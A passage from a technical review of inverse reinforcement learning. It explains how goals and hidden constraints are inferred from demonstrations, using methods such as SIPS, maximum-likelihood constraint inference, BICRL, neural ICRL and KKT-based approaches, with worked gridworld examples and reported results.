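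Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, moved the errors from the expert's actions to its planning. Their simulated expert draws a random search budget, explores that many states with a slightly random search, and follows the resulting partial plan towards a promising state. It plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), runs this model forward for many hypotheses at once:

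1. Draw a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and an initially empty plan.
2. When a new observation arrives, extend the plan of any hypothesis that has run out, by simulating the expert's limited search.
3. Multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the observation under its plan.
4. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, discard weak ones and duplicate strong ones. An optional step proposes goals near the expert's current state, or a new plan from the point where a hypothesis went wrong.

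A goal's probability is the total weight of the hypotheses that contain it. Since the simulated expert plans only a little way ahead, the observer doesn't need a complete solution for every goal in advance.

The paper tested SIPS in four domains: a taxi in a gridworld, a maze with locked doors and three gems, a block-stacking word game, and a simulation of attacks on computer servers. The comparison methods included Bayesian IRL with a fixed limit on computation, and a version that concentrated its computation on the expert's route. The second version needs the whole route in advance, which is impossible in live use. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the route.

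| Domain | Goals | States | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL given the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Block words | 5 | about 10⁵ | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Server attacks | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 87% | 5% | 100% |

Bayesian IRL's scores of 33% and 5% are no better than random guessing because its planning calculation hadn't converged, so they don't show that its model of the expert is worse. When given the route, it beat SIPS in all four domains by this stage, although SIPS was ahead in three of them after the first quarter. The clearest advantage of SIPS is speed. In the maze it averaged 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 seconds for ordinary Bayesian IRL and 7 for the version given the route.

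A small comparison with people is more informative about the model itself. Eight participants judged the expert's goal on ten routes through the maze, six of which contained bad or failed plans. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with Bayesian IRL given the route. On one route, the expert picked up a key, then turned back for a second key needed only for the blue gem. People and SIPS switched to the blue gem, while Bayesian IRL continued to favour the yellow one. Bayesian IRL assumes noise on single actions, which makes it fairly likely that an expert will undo its own moves by accident, so it treated turning back as weak evidence for the blue gem.

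SIPS assumes a model of how experts plan, and that same model generated the bad plans in the accuracy tests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also tested SIPS on routes from five people. It ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the word game, again after three quarters of the route. Its accuracy in the maze fell to 53% when the simulated expert gave up searching much sooner than SIPS assumed.

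### Several goals in one demonstration

An expert may pursue more than one goal in a single demonstration. Suppose the expert on the grid walks around the top of the obstacle to (5,3) and then returns to S through the same squares. At (3,4) it goes right on the way out and left on the way back, and no single goal makes both moves sensible. Under the action model above, the six return moves are e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as probable if the expert is heading for S as if it is still heading for (5,3).

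In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Michini and How divide the demonstration into groups of moves and give each group its own simple reward, which they interpret as a subgoal. "Nonparametric" means that the user doesn't fix the number of groups. In the prior, a move joins an existing group with a probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new group with a small probability. A new subgoal therefore has to explain the moves much better than the existing subgoals do to be worth adding.

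Michini and How report that the method performs about as well as other IRL algorithms on simple examples. It also handles tasks that end where they began, on which the existing algorithms would fail, and needs less computation when there are many states but few demonstrations. But it doesn't learn how the subgoals relate to each other, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) points out, or provide a policy that generalises the expert's strategy. That paper extends the method to do both. Another extension, *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints Using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infers both the subgoals and constraints that apply only during part of a demonstration.

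Sometimes the user already knows how tasks break down into parts. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) uses this knowledge to infer which meal a cook is preparing, from more than a thousand combinations of courses. Many meals share their first steps, so early evidence is weak. After the first 20% of the actions, the method ranked the right meal first 10.5% of the time, compared with 6.0% for an earlier method that returns a single answer without probabilities. After 80% of the actions, the earlier method did better, identifying the right meal 91.5% of the time, compared with 80.3% for the new method. The right meal was among the new method's top three 96.3% of the time at that point.

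### When nobody has a list of goals

The methods for single goals described so far start from a list of possible goals. But an observer often can't write such a list, or it is too long to plan for every goal on it. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) extended SIPS to generate candidate goals as it goes. The paper used the word game again, but the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities depending on the blocks.

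At each step, the algorithm proposes words that would complete the letters already stacked, using statistics about which letters tend to follow each other. It then simulates an expert trying to spell each word and keeps the words that best explain the actual moves. For example, if someone stacks "i" on "nk", "pink" is a natural guess. If they then put "t" on top of the "p", "pink" still fits the stacked letters, but the simulation rules it out because someone spelling "pink" wouldn't cover the block they needed next.

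An experiment with 100 participants and 16 scenarios compared people's guesses with those of three methods. Each method's score was the overlap between its guesses and people's, where 1 means identical. SIPS with proposals scored between 0.33 and 0.36, planning for every possible word scored 0.31, and completing words without any planning scored 0.30 to 0.32. The guesses of two random halves of the participants overlapped by only 0.44, so the scores are closer to the practical maximum than they look, but the differences between the methods are small. The version that best matched people kept only two hypotheses at a time. Like people, it kept "atom" and "custom" among its guesses in a scenario where the first few moves were misleading.

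In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling represent a goal as a short Python program. The program takes a description of the objects in a scene and returns a task for a robot's planner, including what to achieve, in what order, and under which constraints. For example, the task might be to put the utensils upright in the pot in order of size. The same program would also work in a kitchen with different utensils, whereas a list of final positions would not.

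A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, writes candidate programs from one to three demonstrations. The planner then scores them, rejecting any program whose task the demonstration doesn't accomplish. It also looks for other ways to do the task, and gives a lower score if the demonstrator passed up a much better one. A program gets credit for a specific requirement if the demonstration would rarely have met it by chance. For instance, few of the easy ways to put a mug on a coaster keep it upright throughout, so a demonstrator who keeps it upright probably meant to. The vision-language model receives the scores and revises its programs.

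Zandonati and colleagues note that a detour is evidence for a subgoal only if a more direct plan would otherwise have been best. For example, if the planner leaves out the obstacle on the small grid, a trip along row 4 would wrongly count as evidence for a program with a stop there, even though the obstacle already explains the route.

The first test used 35 tasks in which an agent slides objects around a simulated table. The comparison method used the same language model without the planner's scores.

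| Tasks | Demonstrations | Success in new scenes | Without planner scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| With conditions, counting or filtering | 3 | 24% | 14% |

On a real robot arm, the method inferred the right program for three of four long tasks, whether it saw one demonstration or three. Plans based on its programs succeeded in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, success after three demonstrations was 10% and none of the programs was right. Four tasks are too few to estimate a general success rate, but the difference suggests that the language model's guesses were of little use without a check against the demonstrator's alternatives.

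### What a goal can and cannot express

An inferred goal is easier to interpret than a reward map because it is a single claim about the task. "The expert is heading for (5,3)" refers to a real square, and its probability indicates how strongly the moves support it. We can also test the claim by changing the environment. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, used inferred goals to predict what an agent would do when the constraints on its movement changed. If we remove the obstacle, an expert with goal A should walk straight across, whereas the reward map fitted to one detour would still favour row 4.

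The inference is this clear partly because the method considers only the listed goals. Their probabilities always add to 1, even if the true goal isn't among them. Suppose the expert wants to reach (1,5), the top left corner, and gets there by going up twice. An observer who knows about the obstacle but considers only A and B would give B a probability of 86%. The fit doesn't reveal the mistake either, because an expert heading for B would make these two moves with probability 0.22, twice the probability for someone choosing at random among the three available actions. Open-ended proposals reduce this risk but can't remove it, since the observer still considers only the goals that the proposal method can generate.

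Preferences about the route cause a similar problem. An expert who takes row 4 because it dislikes a puddle in row 3 has the same destination as one who would walk through the puddle. An observer who considers only destinations has to treat the detour as noise or as evidence of a different destination. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a single target state is too rigid to capture the goals people attribute to one another. A program can express much more, such as an order of steps or a condition to maintain.

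Some aims have no end state. Abbeel and Ng's middle-lane driver wasn't trying to reach a destination, so that style can be described by a reward for being in the middle lane but not by a list of destinations.

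## Inferring obstacles in a small discrete world

The observers in the previous section needed a map, and an obstacle missing from it led them to infer the wrong goal. Constraint inference instead takes the goal and the rest of the reward as known, and uses the demonstrations to find the obstacles missing from the map.

The difference between a constraint and a large penalty matters in a new environment. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a two-route example. On the small grid, going around (3,3) costs two extra steps, so a penalty of 3 for entering that square is enough to explain why a perfectly rational expert avoids it. Suppose new obstacles also close (3,2) and (3,4), and the agent has time for a longer trip. The shortest way around now takes eight steps, while going straight through costs 4 + 3 = 7, so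 an agent with the penalty walks into the obstacle, whereas one that has learned that (3,3) is forbidden still goes around.

### A better route left unused

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) starts from the following argument. Suppose the expert always takes the most efficient permitted route, and the observer finds a more efficient one that reaches the same goal and breaks no known rule. The expert would have taken that route if it were permitted, so it must break a rule the observer doesn't know about.

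If an expert on the small grid goes up, right four times, and down, at least one of (2,3), (3,3) and (4,3) must be blocked, because only the straight route through them is shorter. That leaves seven possible combinations of blocked cells. If a second demonstration passes through (2,3) and (4,3) on its way around, the obstacle must be at (3,3).

Chou and colleagues turn this into a search over maps. Every square on a demonstrated route must be open, and every unused route that scores better than the demonstrated one must contain at least one blocked square. A square is guaranteed unsafe only if it is blocked in every map that meets these conditions. They tested this on a 5-by-5 grid with diagonal moves and a U-shaped obstacle, which has 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible maps before the first demonstration.

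| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible maps, using the demonstrated routes only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Possible maps, also using the cheaper unused routes | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

More demonstrations could not distinguish the last three maps. The maps differ in two squares, and no task on this grid has a route that is better than the expert's and passes through only one of them. Chou and colleagues also prove more generally that only squares within one step of an obstacle's edge can ever be guaranteed unsafe. Any route to the middle of an obstacle must first cross its outer squares, so those squares are always enough to explain why the expert avoided the route.

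The argument weakens quickly if the expert isn't optimal. When a demonstration may be up to 1 + δ times as long as the shortest permitted route, the observer can rule out only routes shorter than the demonstration's length divided by 1 + δ. With δ = 0.5, a six-step trip rules out routes of fewer than four steps. The small grid has no routes that short, so the observer learns nothing about obstacles from the trip. Researchers still use the argument. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use a learned model of the dynamics to generate better routes near the demonstrations, and treat those routes as evidence of what is forbidden.

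### Scoring a constraint by the routes it removes

When several maps fit, Chou and colleagues let the user rank them, for instance by preferring smooth obstacles. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that this leaves open how to choose the ranking. They rank constraints by how probable they make the demonstrations, using the route-level model of a noisily rational expert. For a route ζ and a set of constraints C,

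P(ζ | C) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z(C) if ζ respects C, and 0 otherwise

Here Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over the routes that C still allows. The reward is known, so exp(R(ζ)) is the same for every C, and a constraint can raise the probability of the demonstrations only by making Z(C) smaller. If all constraints are equally likely in advance, the best one forbids the set of routes that a noisily rational expert would have the highest total probability of taking in an open environment, without forbidding any demonstrated route.

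Suppose five recorded trips on the small grid each take six steps and together use every free square in rows 2 to 4. Forbidding (3,3) rules out all trips through that square, which would otherwise have 79% of the probability. This raises the probability of each recorded trip from 1/38.39 ≈ 0.026 to 1/8 = 0.125, a factor of 4.8. The joint probability of all five trips rises by a factor of about 2,500.

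This rule needs a restricted list of candidates. If C could be any set of states and actions, the rule would always select the one that forbids everything the expert didn't do. Scobee and Sastry mention two remedies, a library of plausible constraints and a penalty on the size of C. They instead consider only minimal constraints, each forbidding a single state, action or feature, and add them one at a time.

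### The greedy search and when it stops

The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Work out how the expert would behave under the constraints found so far, using the backward pass of maximum entropy IRL.
2. Push probability forward through the task and record what share of trips would use each state, action and feature at least once.
3. Discard every candidate that appears in a demonstration, and choose the remaining one with the largest share.
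4. Check how much this constraint improves the fit. If the improvement is no larger than a chosen threshold, stop without adding it. Otherwise add it and return to step 1.

Finding the best combination of constraints is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard, so exact search becomes impractical when there are many candidates. After i rounds, the greedy search is guaranteed to have removed at least 1 − ((i−1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best set of i constraints would remove. That is 75% for two constraints, 70% for three, and never less than 63%. The guarantee does not establish that the chosen constraints exist in the environment.

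The stopping rule uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P_D ‖ P_C) = Σ P_D(ζ) log [P_D(ζ) / P_C(ζ)]

P_D(ζ) is the share of demonstrations that follow route ζ, and P_C(ζ) is the model's prediction. The divergence is zero when the two agree. Only Z changes when the algorithm adds a constraint, so removing a share q of the remaining behaviour lowers the divergence by −log(1 − q). Scobee and Sastry chose a threshold of 0.1, so the search stops when the best candidate would remove less than about 9.5% of the remaining behaviour. Forbidding (3,3) lowers the divergence by 1.57, well above the threshold, so the algorithm adds that constraint. After that, the five trips rule out obstacles on every other square that a six-step route can reach, and the search ends with the correct map.

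### Open squares declared to be walls

Now suppose all five trips happen to pass below the obstacle and together use every free square in rows 2 and 3. The algorithm again forbids (3,3) first, which leaves four routes above the obstacle and four below. Forbidding (3,4) as well removes the upper four and doubles the probability of each trip, from 0.125 to 0.25. The divergence falls by 0.69, nearly seven times the threshold, so the algorithm wrongly marks (3,4), an open square, as an obstacle. It could equally well have chosen (2,4) or (4,4), since every upper route crosses all three squares.

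This needn't be rare. If the expert chooses among the eight detours at random, five trips all pass on the same side one time in 16. The stopping rule also doesn't depend on the number of trips. Scobee and Sastry chose the KL divergence for this property, because the probability of a whole dataset shrinks as the dataset grows. But it means that five trips below the obstacle justify a wall at (3,4) as strongly as five thousand would, although only five thousand would be good evidence that something blocks the upper way.

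A single detour, recorded any number of times, gives a worse result. Suppose the expert always goes up, right four times, and down, and the candidates are single squares:

| Constraint added | Share of remaining behaviour removed | Probability of the demonstrated route |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.026 |
| (2,3) | 84% | 0.17 |
| (4,3) | 67% | 0.50 |
| (3,2) | 50% | 1.00 |

The algorithm picks (2,3) over the real obstacle, (3,3), because slightly more routes cross it (84% compared with 79%). The first choice is a tie between (2,3) and (4,3), and the last is a tie between all five squares of row 2. Once (2,3) and (4,3) are both forbidden, no remaining route enters (3,3), so the algorithm never adds it. The final model predicts the demonstration with certainty, but all three of its walls are false. The unused-route argument, applied to the same demonstration, shows only that at least one of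 (2,3), (3,3) and (4,3) is blocked, which is true.

### Tests with simulated agents and people

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid with diagonal moves. Simulated agents travelled from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and their reward was minus the distance covered. Some squares were blue or green, so constraints could apply to colours as well as to states (individual squares) and actions. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm inferred a colour constraint, an action constraint and state constraints, all of which actually applied to the agents.

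They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging each setting over ten sets of demonstrations. Lowering the threshold produced more false positives (inferred constraints that didn't exist), and adding demonstrations produced fewer. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model's predictions matched the demonstrations very closely, but many of its constraints were false. A user who judged the constraints by how well they reproduced the demonstrations would therefore have picked one of the worst settings.

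The algorithm also missed some real constraints, including a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was on the right, so an agent would hardly ever have made that move anyway, and its absence from the demonstrations was unsurprising. Similarly, in the small grid, only 8% of trips include a step left even without the obstacle, so banning that action would lower the divergence by just 0.08, which is below the threshold. A wall in row 5 would be even harder to find, because no six-step route reaches that row.

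*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) argues that counting missed constraints is misleading for this reason, and reports only false positives. This is a fair way to evaluate the algorithm, since the demonstrations contain no information about a wall that no sensible route approaches. It is less helpful to someone who plans to reuse the map for a different goal, because the new route may run into that wall.

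The second experiment used recordings of sixteen volunteers walking across a room with an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry mapped the paths onto a grid of one-foot squares. They learned the reward from people walking through the same space without the obstacle, then allowed the algorithm to infer only one kind of constraint, that a square was blocked. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the room but missed some of its squares, because forbidding the others had already made those squares unlikely to be visited. It also marked three open squares as blocked. Lowering the threshold might have recovered the missing squares, but could also have added more false ones.

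This is good evidence that the method can locate a real object from human movement. The outline is less reliable, which matters for a robot that has to pass close to the obstacle. The comparison with an empty room also made the task easier than usual, because any habit that people showed in both conditions, such as keeping away from the walls, could become part of the learned reward instead of appearing as an obstacle.

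### Violations and unpredictable outcomes

Scobee and Sastry's method can't infer a constraint that even one demonstration breaks. If one trip out of a thousand crosses (3,3), the algorithm discards that square as a candidate, even if the other 999 strongly suggest an obstacle there. The user therefore has to remove failed demonstrations first, which requires knowing what counts as a failure.

Glazier and colleagues avoid this by inferring soft constraints, which the expert can break but is penalised for breaking. They keep the known reward and use maximum causal entropy IRL to fit an additional penalty for each state, action and colour. They convert each penalty into a probability that the constraint is real by comparing it with σ, the typical spread of rewards. A penalty equal to σ gives a probability of 50%, and larger penalties give higher probabilities. Because this probability is based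 on the size of the penalty, it doesn't necessarily reflect how much evidence there is for the constraint.

On Scobee and Sastry's grid, treating every state with a probability of at least 0.6 as forbidden matched or improved on their results. Glazier and colleagues also tested random grids where 10% of actions were replaced by random moves, and the method almost never added a constraint that didn't exist. However, the penalty in these tests was 50 for breaking a constraint and 4 for an ordinary step. An expert would take twelve extra steps to avoid one violation, so the demonstrations probably contained few deliberate violations.

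Penalties on colours can apply to a new layout, which gives them an advantage over penalties on squares. Glazier and colleagues learned penalties from 50 demonstrations on one grid, then moved the colours, obstacles, start and goal. Across 50 new grids, starting from the old penalties gave higher rewards and faster learning than starting from scratch, although both versions also received 50 demonstrations of each new grid.

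Scobee and Sastry's derivation is exact only for deterministic dynamics. If a move can slip, an expert may land on a forbidden square without having chosen to, and has to decide how much of that risk to accept. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, replace the original noise model with maximum causal entropy and define a constraint as a limit on risk: an action is allowed if its chance of leading to the forbidden square is at most ψ. To estimate ψ, the algorithm takes the highest risk of entering that square that the expert accepted in any demonstration. (It uses a higher value if some nearby square would otherwise have no permitted action.)

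The algorithm was tested on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid where one move in ten went in a random wrong direction. Every square had ψ fixed at 0.25, so the test mainly measured whether the algorithm found the right locations. The first five constraints the algorithm added were all real. The sixth was false and lay at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, while real constraints outside that area remained undetected. The method therefore worked despite the random moves, but it was still limited by demonstrations that covered only part of the grid.

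### A probability for every wall

All of these algorithms return a single set of constraints, even when several sets fit equally well. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) instead introduces Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning (BICRL), which infers a probability distribution over sets of constraints. As Liu and colleagues describe it, each hypothesis marks every state as open or forbidden and includes a penalty for violations. The algorithm samples hypotheses, solves the task for each one, and computes how probable the demonstrations are under that hypothesis. The user can take the most probable hypothesis or average over all of them.

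For example, if the wall at (3,3) is known and only (2,4), (3,4) and (4,4) are in doubt, each might have a 10% prior chance of being blocked. Blocking any of them removes all four upper routes and makes the five trips below the obstacle 2⁵ = 32 times as probable.

| Prior chance that each square is blocked | Probability that the upper way is closed | Probability that (3,4) is blocked |
|---|---|---|
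| 10% | 92% | 34% |
| 1% | 49% | 17% |

With the 10% prior, the observer should be fairly confident that something closes the upper way, but shouldn't assume that the wall is at (3,4), which is more likely to be open than blocked. The greedy algorithm reports a wall on one of the three squares without showing that the choice was arbitrary. The table also shows how much the conclusion depends on the prior. Unlike the KL stopping rule, the calculation uses the number of trips. With ten trips instead of five, the probability that the upper way is closed is 97% even under the 1% prior.

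Papadimitriou and colleagues use the distribution to decide which demonstrations to request next, and to plan cautiously where the map is uncertain. On the small grid, the observer could ask the expert to travel from (1,4) to (5,4). A straight walk would show that all three squares in between are free of obstacles. BICRL can also learn from partial trajectories and suboptimal demonstrations, and it works when actions have random outcomes. In their experiments, it inferred constraints more accurately than earlier methods, which led to safer policies.

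As in Bayesian IRL, repeated planning takes the most computation. One variant infers constraints separately in different parts of the environment and then combines them. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, avoid repeated planning by asking the user to sort demonstrations into ranked groups. The rankings also let the method learn that some violations are more serious than others, but the user has to judge the demonstrations as well as supply them.

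Like Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, BICRL needs a finite list of states. In *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) extended the maximum likelihood approach to simulated pendulums by approximating their motion with a table of states and actions. They found the right constraints with two and four state variables, but the table grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 20 divisions per variable, two variables need 400 entries, four need 160,000, and ten need about ten trillion.

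## Inferring constraints in continuous systems

Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that researchers often use as a test, has 113 state variables, so no algorithm could list its states and consider each one as an obstacle. A demonstration also proves less when states are continuous. A trip through (2,4) on the small grid shows that the whole square is open, but a recorded path through a real room shows only that the points on the path are open, and those points have no area. To conclude anything about the space beside the path, the learner has to assume something about the constraint. Some methods use a neural network, which tends to give nearby states similar values. Others assume a simple shape, such as a box, and look for its position and size.

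### A classifier instead of a list

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, took Scobee and Sastry's maximum likelihood method and replaced its list of candidates with a neural network κ(s,a). The network's output is between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). A route's score κ(ζ) is the product of the scores of its steps, and the probability of a route becomes

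P(ζ) ∝ exp(R(ζ)) × κ(ζ)

The algorithm, known as neural ICRL, then runs in a loop:

1. Train a policy to earn as much of the known reward as possible while keeping its expected violation, the average of 1 − κ(ζ), below a small budget.
2. Sample routes from this policy.
3. Update the network along the gradient, which is the average of ∇log κ(ζ) over the demonstrations minus its average over the sampled routes. This raises κ where the expert goes more often than the policy, and lowers it where the policy goes more often.
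4. Repeat until the policy behaves like the expert.

A regulariser penalises low scores so that the network forbids no more than necessary. Step 1 is slow, so Anwar and colleagues update the network several times on each sample, reweighting the sampled steps to account for the updates.

The formula is close to ordinary IRL. Since exp(R) × κ = exp(R + log κ), the network is fitting a penalty of −log κ for each step. On the small grid, a score of 0.05 at (3,3) is equivalent to a penalty of about 3 for each entry, which a noisily rational expert would sometimes accept. The penalty becomes a constraint only in step 1, where the budget applies no matter how much reward the agent could gain by exceeding it. The difference between a penalty and a constraint matters in a new environment. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue et al., 2025) finds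 that learning a correction to the reward is simpler than learning a constraint, but that the corrected reward may fail to keep an agent safe after a transfer.

Anwar and colleagues tested the loop on Ant and on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. Both robots move backwards more easily than forwards, and the hidden constraint forbade positions below −3. The learned policies matched the expert's reward and safety, but so did those from a variant of GAIL. The researchers then applied the constraints learned from Ant to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a simple robot that moves in a circle. Only the agents using neural ICRL's constraint reached expert level. The other constraints forbade so much that agents obeying them never broke the real limit but earned less than agents that ignored it. For the circling robot, though, the network had been trained on Ant's position alone, so the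 two variables that could matter were chosen in advance.

### An early benchmark

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark with five simulated robots and a highway based on recordings of real traffic, split into 3,041 scenarios. Nobody knows the exact limits that human drivers follow, so the team chose the limits and trained artificial experts to respect them.

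They also introduced a variational method, VICRL, which learns a probability distribution over κ for each state and action instead of a single value. The table gives the percentage of test runs in which the learned policy broke the true limit.

| Task | True limit | Neural ICRL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | position ≥ −3 | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | position ≥ −3 | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | position ≥ −0.015 | 73% | 39% |
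| Walker | position ≥ −3 | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | position ≤ 0.5 | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed | ≤ 40 m/s | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, distance to other cars | ≥ 20 m | 41% | 31% |

The GAIL variant had the lowest violation rates on the highway, 14% and 19%, but it drove much worse. In a HalfCheetah test, the experts sometimes acted at random and broke the limit. Neural ICRL handled these demonstrations best, although its performance fell sharply when 80% of them contained a violation.

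Later work has tried to make the results more dependable. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attaches a confidence level to each learned constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, object to scoring whole routes, because one doubtful step can make an otherwise safe route count as unsafe. Step scores are also multiplied together, so a route of 1,000 steps that each score 0.99 has a total score of about 0.00004. Their algorithm judges individual steps and learns a safe policy without trying to recover the constraint, so there is no learned constraint to compare with a real obstacle.

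### Why several tasks help

The classifier can fit the demonstrations by forbidding everything the expert didn't do, as Scobee and Sastry's rule can when the list of candidate constraints isn't restricted. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by combining demonstrations of several tasks that have different rewards but the same dynamics and constraint.

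They describe the learning process as a game. One player chooses a constraint function c, which assigns a cost to each state and action, and tries to make the learner's total cost exceed the expert's by as much as possible. The other player, the learner, chooses a policy for each task and tries to earn as much reward as possible without exceeding the permitted cost. The same c applies to every task, so assigning a high cost to a state that any expert used raises that expert's total cost, which works against the first player's goal.

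On the small grid, a single detour along row 4 led the greedy search to put false walls at (2,3), (4,3) and (3,2). Suppose we also record three more experts, one walking up column 2, one up column 4 and one along row 2. Together, their trips pass through all three squares, so the walls can't be there, and only an obstacle at (3,3) can explain the original detour.

Kim and colleagues tested constraint inference on Ant, a simulated robot, in a maze. The learner trained in a version where the robot could pass through the walls, and had to infer the walls from experts performing ten tasks. A network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and then averaging their outputs or taking the maximum also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze.

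Recovering a constraint exactly takes far more variety. Kim and colleagues prove that it can be done with as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, if each policy would earn more reward without the constraint. Even the small grid would need 100 policies. They regard exact recovery as too strong a goal, and prove instead that a policy trained under the learned constraint can earn at least as much reward as the expert while being almost as safe. That guarantee doesn't require the learned constraint to be correct in places the policy has no reason to visit.

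### Paths that press against a boundary

Control theorists instead rely on the fact that an expert's path will run right up to a constraint's boundary if that constraint is the only thing stopping the expert from doing better. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the best solution to a constrained problem normally has to satisfy, express this precisely.

Suppose a robot on a line wants to reach position 10 and pays a cost of C(x) = (x − 10)² for stopping at x. A wall at an unknown position θ blocks everything beyond it, so the robot must satisfy g(x) = x − θ ≤ 0. We see the robot stop at 7. The KKT conditions use a multiplier λ, which measures how hard the robot presses against the wall:

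- The robot is on the permitted side: x − θ ≤ 0.
- The wall can only push back, not pull: λ ≥ 0.
- The wall pushes only on contact: λ(x − θ) = 0.
- The push balances the robot's wish to move: C′(x) + λg′(x) = 2(x − 10) + λ = 0.

At x = 7 the last condition gives λ = 6. Since λ isn't zero, the third condition requires θ = 7, so one demonstration locates the wall exactly. If the robot had stopped at 10, λ would be zero and we would know only that the wall is at 10 or beyond. The inference relies on the assumed cost being right. A robot whose cost was lowest at 7 would produce the same demonstration without a wall.

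Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, apply these conditions to whole trajectories, with an extra term for the dynamics. They describe the forbidden region as a union of boxes, and a solver searches for box positions and multipliers that satisfy the conditions for every demonstration. To check a point, they add the requirement that it is safe and run the solver again. If no solution exists, the point must be unsafe, provided the assumptions hold.

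The expert only needs to be locally optimal, meaning that no small change to the path would improve it. An expert who takes the longer way around a building can still satisfy the conditions. The earlier argument from unused routes assumed that the expert took the best route overall. But the user has to supply equations for the dynamics and the general shape of the constraint. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) builds on the same conditions.

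### Counterfactual KKT

The KKT conditions need equations that few people could write down for a walking robot, while neural ICRL learns by trying things that may be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues, who infer constraints from better routes near the demonstrations, designed their method, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), to avoid both problems. The constraint is a neural network ĉ, which is positive where a state is forbidden. Training works as follows:

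1. Fit a second neural network to the recorded transitions, to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Take a stretch of 24 expert steps, change the actions at random, and use the learned dynamics to predict where the new actions would lead. Do this 64 times for each stretch.
3. Add up the predicted reward of each altered route, plus an estimate of what the agent could still earn afterwards. Keep the route if it beats the expert's own actions.
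4. Train ĉ to be positive on average along the routes that were kept, while satisfying an approximate version of the KKT conditions on the demonstrations.

The loss in step 4 has two parts:

L = L_KKT + L_CF, where L_CF = average over kept routes of max(m − mean ĉ along the route, 0)²

L_CF is zero once the mean of ĉ along every kept route reaches the margin m. L_KKT penalises four things on the expert's steps: an imbalance between the reward's pull and the constraint's push, positive values of ĉ, a push where ĉ isn't zero, and values of ĉ far from zero. The last penalty stops the network from treating all the expert's states as far from any boundary. L_KKT only approximates the KKT conditions because it handles each step separately and computes λ from ĉ. Training was unstable when Zhang and colleagues tried the full conditions.

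Step 3 relies on the argument from unused routes, which holds here if the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact. The argument doesn't establish which part of a better route is forbidden, so on the small grid L_CF would push up the average over (2,3), (3,3) and (4,3), although only (3,3) is blocked. Zhang and colleagues checked the kept routes against the true constraints in their robot tests. They found that 92% to 100% of the routes broke the constraint, and 75% to 100% of the states on them were forbidden.

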